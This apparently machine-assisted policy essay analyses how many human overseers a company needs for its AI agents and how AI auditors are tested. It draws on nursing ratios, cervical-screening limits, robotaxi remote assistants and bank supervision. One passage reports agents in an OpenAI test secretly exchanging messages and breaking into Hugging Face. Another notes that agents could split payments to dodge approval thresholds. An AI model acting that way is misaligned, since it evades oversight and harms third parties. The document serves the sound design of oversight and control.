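For the first method, staff collect faulty and faultless past actions and see which ones the auditor flags. If it catches 90 of 100 known faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. The share of faultless actions it flags estimates its false alarm rate. The number of test cases doesn't have to grow with the number of actions, so this takes about as much work for 160,000 actions as for 40,000.

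Measuring the two rates separately is important because overall accuracy can favor an auditor that catches nothing. An auditor that passed everything would judge 99% of Larkfield's actions correctly, because 99% are faultless. The auditor in the example judges only 95% correctly, because it raises so many false alarms, but it catches 360 faults a week.

Agreement between auditors can mislead in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of two graders that agree 100% of the time because they both pass everything. A company would therefore learn very little from finding that a second auditor nearly always agreed with its first.

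Random samples often contain too few faults to test an auditor. In another of Jarmak's examples, 20 items in 1,000 are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two. If the auditor misses one of them, its measured detection rate falls from 100% to 50%. Jarmak's alternative is to draw 40 items from each of three groups (routine, borderline and defective) and adjust the results for how common each group really is.

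Known cases can test only for faults that somebody has thought of. They also become less useful if they look artificial or if the auditor has been tuned by its developers to pass them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests of its models and combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and deliberate attempts to find failures.

This is why people also need to check actions that the auditor did not flag. Of the 37,660 unflagged actions each week, 40 are faulty, or about one in 940. After dealing with the flags, and ignoring the extra time for corrections, Larkfield's overseers have 26 hours left, enough to check 260 of the unflagged actions. They would find no faults in about three weeks out of four.

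A single clean week would therefore prove little. Suppose an update to the model reduces the share of faults the auditor catches from 90% to 50%. The auditor would then miss 200 faults a week, but a sample of 260 would still have about a one in four chance of containing none of them. Over four weeks, the overseers would expect to find five or six faults, compared with about one when the auditor was working well. Larkfield would probably notice, but by then several hundred customers might have felt the effects.

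Retesting the auditor on known faults reveals a decline faster than human samples do. If Larkfield retested its auditor on the 100 known faults after the update, it would see the number caught fall from about 90 to about 50 that same day. It makes sense to repeat the test whenever the auditor's model or instructions change, and to use the slower human samples to look for faults the test doesn't include. Each new fault people find can become a test case.

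Some of the overseers' sample has to come from actions that the auditor rated perfectly safe, because an auditor with a blind spot would give a faulty action a low score. Actions that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be faulty than lower-scoring ones, but a sample of only those would miss such faults. The people who check the sample also miss faults, so in practice it would have to be larger than these figures suggest.

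An auditor can also fail by not running. Jarmak separates whether a checker ran on the right piece of work from whether its judgement was good. If the auditor stops receiving actions from one of Larkfield's platforms, it will raise fewer flags, which may look like an improvement. Comparing the number of actions the agents took with the number the auditor scored would reveal the gap, much as a count of test results would have revealed the missing COVID-19 cases.

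Finally, a flag has to be able to stop the action it flags. Jarmak describes reviews that record a rejection but don't block the action. Larkfield could test for this by having an agent attempt a harmless but clearly faulty payment to one of Larkfield's own accounts. It could then check whether the auditor flags the payment, how long an overseer takes to reject it, and whether the money moves anyway.

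## Staffing ratios and workload limits in other kinds of work

In the US, the law limits how many patients one nurse may look after in some hospitals and how many cervical smears one person may examine in a laboratory each day. It sets no such limits for robotaxi companies or bank supervisors, although a few people oversee a great deal in both fields.

### Nurses and patients

In 1999, California became the first US state to pass a law requiring minimum nurse-to-patient ratios throughout its hospitals. Under the rules, which took effect in 2004, a nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care and four in an emergency department. The limit on general medical and surgical wards was six until the state lowered it to five in 2005. The limits apply at all times, so a hospital needs someone to cover each nurse's breaks. It must also assess how ill its patients are and add nurses when patients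 need more care.

Nursing is similar to oversight in that part of a nurse's job is to notice early when a patient is getting worse. A nurse with too many patients may notice this too late.

The best-known evidence is a 2002 study by Linda Aiken and colleagues of 232,342 surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days. Going from four patients per nurse to eight therefore corresponds to 31% higher odds (1.07^4 ≈ 1.31). If 2% of patients die at the lower workload, about 2.6% die at the higher one. Each extra patient was also associated with 23% higher odds of burnout among nurses, so heavy workloads may also reduce the future supply of nurses.

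This study compared different hospitals at one time. A hospital with more nurses may also have better doctors or equipment, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. Jack Needleman and colleagues avoided much of this problem in 2011 by comparing patients within a single large hospital. The risk of death was 2% higher for each shift a patient spent on a unit at least eight nursing hours below its target. It was 4% higher for each shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges, which a count of patients per nurse doesn't capture.

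Neither of those studies tested a law. In 2012, Andrew Cook and colleagues compared California hospitals that already met the new ratios with hospitals that had to add nurses. The law reduced the number of patients per nurse in the second group, but measured patient safety did not improve relative to the first group. Matthew McHugh and colleagues later compared 27 hospitals in Queensland, Australia, that had to meet a new ratio with 28 that did not, before and after the change. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, with a plausible range of 1% to 14%.

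Judging by these studies, very heavy workloads probably harm patients. The studies are weaker evidence that any particular legal ratio will save lives, because the effect depends on how far staffing fell short of the ratio and whom hospitals hire to meet it.

Cost is the main objection. When Massachusetts considered a similar law in 2018, a state commission estimated that it would cost between $676 million and $949 million a year, and about 70% of voters rejected it. In Queensland, McHugh and colleagues estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. That estimate depends on the study's conclusion that the extra nurses caused those improvements.

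Opponents also say that fixed ratios are too rigid. Five stable patients may need less attention than three unstable ones, yet a ward at its limit of five patients per nurse can't accept another patient, even for an hour, without finding another nurse. California's rules let a hospital add nurses when patients are sicker, but don't let it go below the minimum when they are healthier.

### The limit on cervical smears

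Cytotechnologists are laboratory workers who examine cells from cervical smears, or Pap tests, under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that may lead to it. Most slides are normal, so the work is largely a search for rare abnormalities, like an AI overseer's search for rare faults.

Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the US limit on cytology screening to a November 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article about cut-price laboratories that gave their screeners a reason to rush. Some paid by the case, and some set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the following year, and the rules under it allow one person to screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work.

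The 100 slides must also take at least eight hours. For a shorter day, the limit is:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

Someone who screens for four hours may examine up to 50 slides. The limit is 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes per slide, so a laboratory that finished a slide in four minutes would break the rule no matter how few slides it examined.

Each person also has an individual limit, which may be lower than 100. The laboratory must base this limit on the person's past accuracy and reassess it at least every six months. The federal rules forbid laboratories from using 100 as a performance target.

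### Counting slides that a machine has read first

Since 2003, laboratories have been able to use devices that scan a slide and select the areas, called fields of view, most likely to contain abnormal cells. The cytotechnologist looks at those fields and, if they appear normal, can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest. If anything looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist must examine the whole slide.

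Laboratories weren't sure how to count slides that needed both kinds of review until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settled the question in July 2010. The FDA had approved one device with a limit of 200 slides a day and another with a limit of 170, but the instructions didn't make clear whether a slide reviewed both ways counted as half a slide, one or one and a half.

| What the person examines | Counts as | Most slides in 8 hours | Time per slide at that pace |
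|---|---|---|---|
| The whole slide, without the device | 1 | 100 | 4.8 minutes |
| Only the fields the device selected | 0.5 | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| The selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 | 66 | 7.2 minutes |

Suppose a cytotechnologist looks at 120 slides with the device in a day, and 20 of them need a full review. The 100 negative slides count as 50 and the other 20 count as 30, for a total of 80. That leaves room for 20 slides examined without the device.

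How much the device helps therefore depends on the share of slides, *p*, that need a full review. The average slide counts as 0.5 + *p*, so the daily maximum is 100 ÷ (0.5 + *p*). That is 166 slides if 10% need a full review, 125 if 30% do, and 100 if half do. If more than half do, the person could review more slides without the device.

Some people in the field think a slide that needs both reviews should count as one, because the first look has already given the cytotechnologist an impression of it. The higher count may also give cytotechnologists who are under pressure to get through many slides a reason not to look further. A slide reported as negative after the first look counts as half a slide toward the daily limit, while one that gets both reviews counts as one and a half.

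The same calculation works for AI-assisted review. Suppose Larkfield had a tool that highlighted the doubtful part of each action, and an overseer spent 3 minutes on that part before either clearing the action or doing a full check, which took another 6 minutes. In the second January, the overseers' 260 hours would cover 4,333 actions a week if 10% needed the full check. If half needed it, they would cover 2,600, the same number as without the tool.

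### Rescreening and its limits

Laboratories must also have a second person re-examine at least 10% of the cases that a cytotechnologist has called negative, because a cap on speed can't guarantee careful work. They choose some of these cases at random and include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The second review has to happen before the patient gets the result, and the cytotechnologist shouldn't know in advance which slides it will include.

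A random 10% of slides contains only about a tenth of the mistakes, and the second person may miss some of those too. Rescreening is therefore more useful for identifying a cytotechnologist who misses too much than for catching individual mistakes. When a patient has a new high-grade abnormality, the laboratory also reviews that patient's negative slides from the previous five years.

Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, says the figure of 100 has no scientific basis. She says that studies have found lower accuracy at higher volumes, and that a laboratory should decide what share of abnormalities it wants to detect and then set the limit that achieves it. She still credits the limits with some of the improvement in laboratories since 1988. But the same reform made rescreening and reviews of old slides compulsory, so it is hard to tell how much the limits contributed.

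Later advice favoured a slower pace. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, published a recommendation that cytotechnologists average no more than 70 slides a day under the same counting rule. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers alone would not be enough.

Practice has often fallen short of the rules. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had the maximum as their individual limit, which suggests that few laboratories adjusted it to the person. He had never seen a laboratory catch someone going too fast. When he found such cases with a calculator, the laboratory was completely surprised, because its forms recorded the number of slides but made it hard to compare that number with the hours. When someone exceeds the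 limit, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide that person examined that day.

States can set lower limits. New York allows a screener 80 gynecologic slides a day, or up to 96 if the screener is experienced and accurate and the laboratory director approves in writing. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* proposed replacing both figures with 100. It would keep a rule that laboratories reassess screeners every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with a semi-automated device. This is sensible because a screener's accuracy with the old method may not carry over to the new one.

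### Robotaxis and remote assistants

A robotaxi drives itself, but it can request advice from a person in an operations centre, for example about how to get around a blocked lane. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 of these remote assistants on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, which is about 43 cars per assistant.

Fleet size overstates the workload, because some cars are always charging, under repair or parked. Waymo's weekly mileage gives a better estimate. Together, its cars drive a little over 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. Dividing that hourly total by a car's average speed gives the average number of cars on the road.

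| Assumed average speed, including stops | Cars on the road | Cars per assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2,380 | 34 |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 |

The speeds are assumptions, and more cars must be out at busy times than at night. The 70 assistants include a specialist team that handles collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 may be available for ordinary requests.

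Even the corrected ratio doesn't measure how busy the assistants are, which depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes. The assistants work from a shared pool instead of watching particular cars. When a car sends a request, an available assistant answers it, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. If 1,600 cars each sent one request an hour, 70 assistants would spend 19% of their time answering them at 30 seconds per request, or 76% at two minutes per request.

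In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants, and all seven refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In its reply, Waymo treated its ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential business information, although it published the number of assistants and the fleet size the same day. Waymo also said that its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to and resolve most of them before an assistant answers. Both claims are plausible, but nobody outside the company can check them without the underlying figures.

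Markey's report found no federal standards for this work, so companies set their own. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, has its assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility's reply, in the same set of letters, describes shifts of less than eight hours with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

The companies argue that a shortage of assistants would not be dangerous, because the vehicle does the driving and can stop safely if nobody answers. A shortage is therefore much less serious for robotaxis than for an agent that sends a payment while its overseer is busy. But a stopped car can still block a road, and a ratio that works on an ordinary day can fail when many machines meet the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation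 at dark traffic lights at about the same time, and slow responses added to the congestion.

An assistant can also give the wrong answer. The companies told Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice. But his report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. One incident can't show how often such errors happen.

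Zoox, another robotaxi company, has the most useful rule for an organisation that runs agents. In its reply, published with Interiano's, Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more assistants, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The letter doesn't include the workload at which Zoox takes these steps, or how often it takes them.

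China's Ministry of Transport set a fixed minimum ratio in trial guidelines issued in December 2023. Fully autonomous taxis may operate with remote safety officers in areas approved by a city government if there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. In the middle row of the table, this ratio would require about 530 people instead of 70. The comparison is rough, because supervising three cars is a different job from answering requests for help. The ratio is also the same for every company, so one whose cars rarely need help would need as many officers per car as one whose cars often do.

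### Bank supervisors and Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises many American banks. It had no fixed ratio of supervisors to banks or to their assets. Between 2016 and 2022, banking assets grew by 37% while its supervisory staff shrank by 3%, according to its 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. Assets per supervisor therefore rose by 41%.

Part of that increase is inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 22% over the same period, so assets per supervisor grew by roughly 16% in real terms. Assets are also an imperfect measure of supervisory work, since a large bank with simple loans may be easier to examine than a small one with unusual risks.

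Silicon Valley Bank was an unusual risk because its customers were mostly technology and life sciences companies, and most of their deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Yet the hours supervisors spent on it fell from 2017 to 2019, and again in 2020 during the pandemic.

The Federal Reserve had different supervisory programmes for banks above and below $100 billion in assets. About eight people supervised Silicon Valley Bank while it was in the lower group. It crossed the threshold in February 2021, and in March the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco asked for 12 more people, which would bring the team to 20. The request was approved in June, but by December 2022 the team had only 15 people.

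A team of 20 would have been two and a half times as large as the earlier one, almost enough to keep up with a bank that had tripled in size. But the new team arrived after most of the growth and then needed months to understand the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* adds that the earlier examiners may have had little experience with a bank of this size and complexity. One of the bank's directors told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

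In March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and the bank failed the next day. A shortage of supervisors was only part of the explanation. The review's first finding was that the bank's managers and board had failed. The review also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and been slow to make it fix the ones they knew about. It also cited looser rules and a change in policy that made supervisors less assertive. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

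Supervisors had found many of the faults. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to deal with several of them, but the bank failed before they delivered it. More staff might have finished the agreement sooner, but much of the delay came from the number of people who had to agree. The review says the effect of the staffing shortage is hard to quantify.

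Other reviews emphasize other causes. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, found that supervision had not evolved as SVB grew and became more complex. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general put more of the blame on supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture. In September 2026, the initial findings of an independent review pointed to risk aversion and scattered decision-making among supervisors, not deregulation (Law360, *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*). Those findings reassess three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026) in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, so they are more a new interpretation than new evidence.

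Michelle Bowman, who is in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, argued instead in a July 2026 speech that supervisors had lost focus on the most serious financial risks, and that more findings don't mean better supervision. This is a fair warning for any company that measures its overseers by how many faults they record. It doesn't show that there were enough supervisors, because overworked people may also lose sight of what matters most.

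There is more direct evidence of a staffing problem at Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* reports that Signature's main federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said it had lacked the resources to adequately staff the team that examined the bank.

### What each rule counts and what transfers to agents

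The four kinds of work differ in what people count and in what happens when they reach a limit.

| Work | What people count | What happens at the limit | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing in California | Patients per nurse at any moment | The hospital finds another nurse or stops admitting patients to the unit | Much of the difference between patients |
| Cervical screening in the US | Slides per person and per hour, weighted by the kind of review | The remaining slides wait or go to someone else | How difficult each slide is |
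| Robotaxis at Zoox | How busy the assistants are | The company adds assistants or withdraws cars | Whether the assistants' advice is right |
| Large-bank supervision in the US | The bank's assets | The bank moves to a stricter programme | How fast the bank is growing, and whether it fixes its faults |

A limit on patients per nurse works partly because patients are roughly comparable, though one may need several times as much care as another. One AI agent might take a thousand times as many consequential actions as another, so a limit on agents per overseer wouldn't keep workloads even. A limit on items reviewed per hour, as in cervical screening, avoids this problem.

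Demand on hospital and laboratory staff also has natural limits, because a hospital has a fixed number of beds and a laboratory can't receive more smears than doctors take. A robotaxi fleet can grow only as fast as the company buys cars. Agents have no comparable limit, because someone can copy one in seconds and each copy can work all night.

A workload limit should therefore come with a rule for the work above it. A laboratory doesn't report a smear as normal because its staff have reached their limit of 100 slides. If Larkfield applied that principle in its second January, 37,400 consequential actions a week would have to wait. The company would need to hire 187 more overseers, cut the number of consequential actions by 93.5%, or accept that some go ahead unchecked. A cap that only stopped overseers from rushing would improve their checks but wouldn't affect the actions they never see.

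The counting rule for machine-assisted slides transfers well to AI oversight if a company measures its own review times instead of borrowing the weights of 0.5 and 1.5. But a cytotechnologist looks at part of every slide, while overseers see only the actions an AI auditor flags. Limiting the overseers' workload can't protect against what the auditor misses, so some form of rescreening becomes more important.

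Silicon Valley Bank shows the danger of waiting until a threshold is reached before asking for staff. The request for a larger team took about three months to approve, and five of the 20 posts were still empty 21 months after the request. At Larkfield's rate of growth, the number of consequential actions would rise by 41% in three months and reach 11 times its starting level in 21 months.

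## Writing a staffing rule for AI agents

Some American hospitals and laboratories work under numerical staffing limits, but no government seems to have set a general one for AI agents. The EU's AI Act comes closest, as it will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it lets each organisation decide how many people that takes.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help overseers remember that people tend to rely too much on such systems. *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation remains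 free to decide how to organise its resources, so the article sets no ratio.

The two articles give a number only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work if two checks would be disproportionate.

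None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

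The amendments also weakened a duty that already applies to every organisation using AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they have to support their staff's learning, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The burden on small companies was part of the reason for the change.

Many office agents may never come under the high-risk rules. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. An agent that assesses insurance customers' risk might be high-risk, while one that files Larkfield's invoices probably isn't. The paper also argues that the rules don't clearly require organisations to carry out the oversight measures a system's builder specifies. Article 26 mentions implementing those measures, so a court might disagree, but the organisation would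 still choose its own staffing level.

### US proposals and guidance elsewhere

The main American proposals cover companies that develop the most advanced models, so they wouldn't affect an insurer that only uses agents. In November 2026, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would create outside checks on developers and civil penalties, and would let states adopt stricter rules.

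*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. A rival bill, the MONITOR Act, would go further and require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, but neither is law. In California, the proposed Assure Act would put third-party auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

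These proposals raise the question of who should pay the checkers. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent. The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

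Singapore and Australia assign responsibility for AI but do not appear to set a ratio of deployers to overseers. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a Singaporean framework for AI agents that allocates responsibility both inside and outside the organisation using them. Australian government departments must name an accountable official and publish a statement about their use of AI.

An Australian court ruling from 2018 could have a larger effect on staffing. A majority of the judges held that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision, because no authorised officer had reached a conclusion. If the law reserves certain decisions for an official, a department may therefore be unable to rely on checking a sample of them.

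### How many overseers Larkfield needs

Without a legal number to follow, a company can calculate its own:

overseers needed = high-risk actions a week × hours per review ÷ (protected hours per overseer × target utilisation)

In its second January, Larkfield's agents take 4,000 high-risk actions a week. Checking them all at 6 minutes each takes 400 hours. Each overseer has 20 protected hours a week, and planning to use only 16 of them (80%) keeps queues short. Larkfield therefore needs 25 overseers, or one for every 80 agents and one for every 24 deployers, but it has 13.

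The 25 overseers would have 100 spare hours a week to review random samples, which they can postpone when a high-risk action arrives. Auditing each of the 2,000 agents once a year would add 125 hours a week and bring the total to 33 overseers, if each audit took 3.25 hours like the spreadsheet audits.

The answer also depends on when new staff can start. If hiring and training take three months and the load keeps growing fourfold a year, Larkfield will need 36 overseers for review alone by the time the new staff are ready.

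The number of overseers Larkfield needs for review depends even more on what counts as high-risk and how long a check takes. The table gives the number for each case.

| Share of actions that are high-risk | 3 minutes per review | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| 10% | 13 | 25 | 50 |
| 20% | 25 | 50 | 100 |

The same 2,000 agents could need from 7 to 100 overseers. If only 5% of actions were high-risk, Larkfield's 13 overseers would be just enough, so a manager could hide the shortage by relabelling half of the high-risk actions. Someone other than the deployers should decide which actions count as high-risk.

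*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) suggests how a bank could make that decision. Agents would carry out reversible, low-stakes actions alone, and people would check intermediate ones afterwards. Above a threshold based on risk and amount, a person would have to approve the action first, and some actions would be off limits to agents. The paper leaves the thresholds to future work.

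A company can also make actions less risky. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that restricting what an agent can reach or change may allow it to work with less supervision. For example, if Larkfield's agents could only prepare large payments for an employee to send, those payments would no longer be the agents' actions, but the employee would need time to check them.

A universal ratio would account for none of this. Suppose a regulator required one overseer for every 80 agents. Two companies with 800 agents each would both have to employ ten overseers. If the first company's agents mostly answered staff questions and took a total of 80 high-risk actions a week, it would have only eight hours of review to do. If the second company's agents each approved 20 large payments a week, it would have 1,600 hours of review and need 100 overseers.

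### A minimum number of overseers

A regulator could still set a minimum for each company or industry, and a company could adopt one for itself. This is the easiest kind of rule to enforce, because an inspector can count people and managers can't quietly shrink the team when money is short. California's nurse staffing law reduced the number of patients per nurse.

But a company can meet a minimum just by giving people oversight titles. A year earlier, Larkfield's policies listed 25 people with oversight roles, the number it now needs, but only ten of them passed the tests of skill, access, time and authority.

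A minimum also doesn't create qualified candidates. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU AI Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while the UK AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000. Larkfield would need claims experts instead of AI researchers, but it could also struggle to find them if every insurer had to hire at the same time.

The cost falls hardest on small organisations. Suppose a small firm has ten agents that each work like the average agent at Larkfield. Together they take 20 high-risk actions a week, which need two hours of review. If the firm had to employ one overseer on the same terms as Larkfield's, it would pay for eight times the review capacity it needs.

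### A cap on reviews per person

Limiting how many actions one person may review protects the quality of each check, as the limit on cervical smears is meant to do. At 6 minutes per review, each Larkfield overseer could review up to 160 actions in their 16 hours a week. A manager could no longer deal with a backlog by telling overseers to hurry.

An overseer could get around the cap by opening 20 actions together and recording one review, or by recording more hours than they worked. The rule therefore has to define a review as covering one action and take the times from the system's log. The cap barely affects the small firm, because 20 reviews a week is far below it.

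Larkfield's 13 overseers could review 2,080 high-risk actions a week under this cap. The other 1,920 would go ahead unchecked unless a second rule made them wait.

### A cap on agents or their actions

The most direct way to keep deployment from outgrowing oversight is to limit what agents may do. If Larkfield allowed only as many high-risk actions as its overseers could check, deployers who wanted more would have to help pay for more overseers or make their agents safer. With the present team, the cap would be 2,080 high-risk actions a week, 48% below the current number.

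A cap on the number of agents is simpler than a cap on high-risk actions but easier to evade, since a deployer can merge five agents into one with wider permissions. A cap on high-risk actions gives deployers a reason to split those actions into smaller ones. If payments above $5,000 need approval, an agent could avoid it by sending $9,000 in two payments, so the rule should add together payments to the same person. If the small firm's only overseer fell ill, its agents' high-risk work would stop.

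Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, would go much further. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he says he thinks people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, and he would outlaw large swarms. He bases part of his argument on an OpenAI test of 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. They found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

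Davenport gives no measurements to support the figure of ten, but it is close to the limit implied by Larkfield's numbers, since an overseer with 20 hours a week could check every consequential action of ten agents. At that limit, Larkfield would need at least 200 overseers. The argument is stronger for agents that work together than for separate ones that file invoices or answer staff questions. A ban on swarms would also rule out useful work, such as OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

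In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha and colleagues propose putting legal limits into software that acts as fast as the agents do. A responsible person writes rules in advance, and a program checks each proposed action against them, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Blycha and colleagues compare this to setting the prices at which a computer may buy and sell shares, where the person who sets the prices remains responsible for every trade.

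The rules would also limit how often agents may send actions to a person. If too many arrive, the software would narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes similar controls that tighten in response to signs such as an unstable review queue. Unlike a policy document, this kind of software could enforce Larkfield's cap continuously.

People can't write a rule for everything, so an agent could stay within its spending limit, deal only with approved companies and still mislead customers about prices. The software also can't make a person think carefully about the actions it sends them. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge both limits and list testing the design in practice as an open question.

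### Published staffing figures

A regulator that doesn't know the right number of overseers could require companies to publish how many they have. Customers, insurers and investors could then ask why one company has three times as many agents per overseer as another. Researchers would also get consistent yearly figures, which nobody collects now. US federal agencies already have to publish lists of how they use AI, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.

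Companies would naturally choose definitions that make their ratios look better. The ratio of security staff to developers seemed to improve greatly when a survey began to include volunteers, and Larkfield could make its own ratio look better by counting deployers who check their own agents as overseers. A useful rule would require companies to report separately the number of overseers who pass all four tests, their protected hours, the number of high-risk actions and the share of those actions reviewed.

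This might take the small firm a day a year. The bigger risk is that the figures make a shortage of overseers look normal. If every insurer published about 150 agents per overseer, Larkfield's 154 would seem unremarkable.

### A required result

A rule could require overseers to find a certain share of known faults in a test, instead of prescribing staff numbers. The company would be free to hire people, train them or buy better tools, and the test would measure something much closer to what the public cares about than the number of staff.

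Larkfield's figures show why this might achieve more than a headcount. At 80% utilisation, its 13 overseers can check 52% of high-risk actions. If they notice 39% of the faults they look at, as the programmers in the earlier experiment did, they find about 20% of all faulty high-risk actions. Hiring 12 more people would raise this to 39%. Raising the existing 13 overseers' detection rate to 75% would have the same effect.

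The required result has to combine the share of actions checked with the share of faults caught in those actions. Otherwise a company could pass by checking very few actions very well. It could also make the test easier to pass by choosing easy faults, assigning its best people or warning them in advance. An outside body could prevent much of this by choosing the faults and mixing them into ordinary work, as long as someone stopped the fake actions from taking effect.

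Testing can take up much of a small organisation's review time. A test with 100 faulty and 100 faultless actions takes 20 hours, which is ten weeks of the small firm's review time. If the test has only 20 faults and the reviewer catches 18, the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Small firms in the same trade could share a set of test cases and combine their results, although the combined results would hide differences between firms.

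For Larkfield, the best choice is probably a cap on high-risk actions combined with a test of whether reviewers find faults. The cap ties the growth of deployment to the hours available for review. Both measures can be scaled down for a small firm, unlike a minimum headcount.

### Who counts, and who is independent

All five rules depend on who counts as an overseer. Article 26 mentions competence and authority, which match two of the four tests at Larkfield. The other two, access to logs and protected time, would have to come under "support", which the article doesn't define. A company's own rule should include all four tests and require regular retesting, because a promotion or a new system can take away someone's time or access.

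The rule needs a separate condition for independence. Overseers who run agents shouldn't check their own, and they shouldn't report to a manager whose targets depend on those agents. JPMorgan had model reviewers, but the trading side could put pressure on them. The condition in Anthropic's draft bill, that pay must not depend on results, is a sensible minimum for employees and outside auditors. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because an auditor may still hope the client will renew the contract.

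A small firm may have nobody independent to appoint as reviewer. It could exchange reviews with a similar firm or hire an outside reviewer for two hours a week, but in either case the outsider would need access to customers' data.

The EU's two-person check catches more faults but requires more overseers. If two people separately checked each of Larkfield's high-risk actions, the company would need 50 overseers. If each person detected 39% of faults and their mistakes were independent, at least one of the two would notice 63% of faults.

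### How much credit automated auditing earns

An AI auditor shouldn't count as an overseer, but it can reduce the hours of human review a company needs. Davenport would give it little or no credit, because people should do the monitoring. Blycha and colleagues would let a trained AI checker block an action or send it to a person, but never approve it. If people kept approving the same kind of action, the checker could propose a new rule, and a person would decide once whether to adopt it.

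As a middle course, Larkfield could let the auditor clear some high-risk actions and have people check a share of the cleared ones. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 actions are faulty, and the auditor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 234 actions, all of which people review, and clears 3,766, including four faulty ones.

| Share of cleared actions that people also check | Hours of review a week | Overseers needed | Faulty actions that no person sees |
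|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 25 | 0 |
| Half | 212 | 14 | 2 |
| A quarter | 118 | 8 | 3 |
| None | 23 | 2 | 4 |

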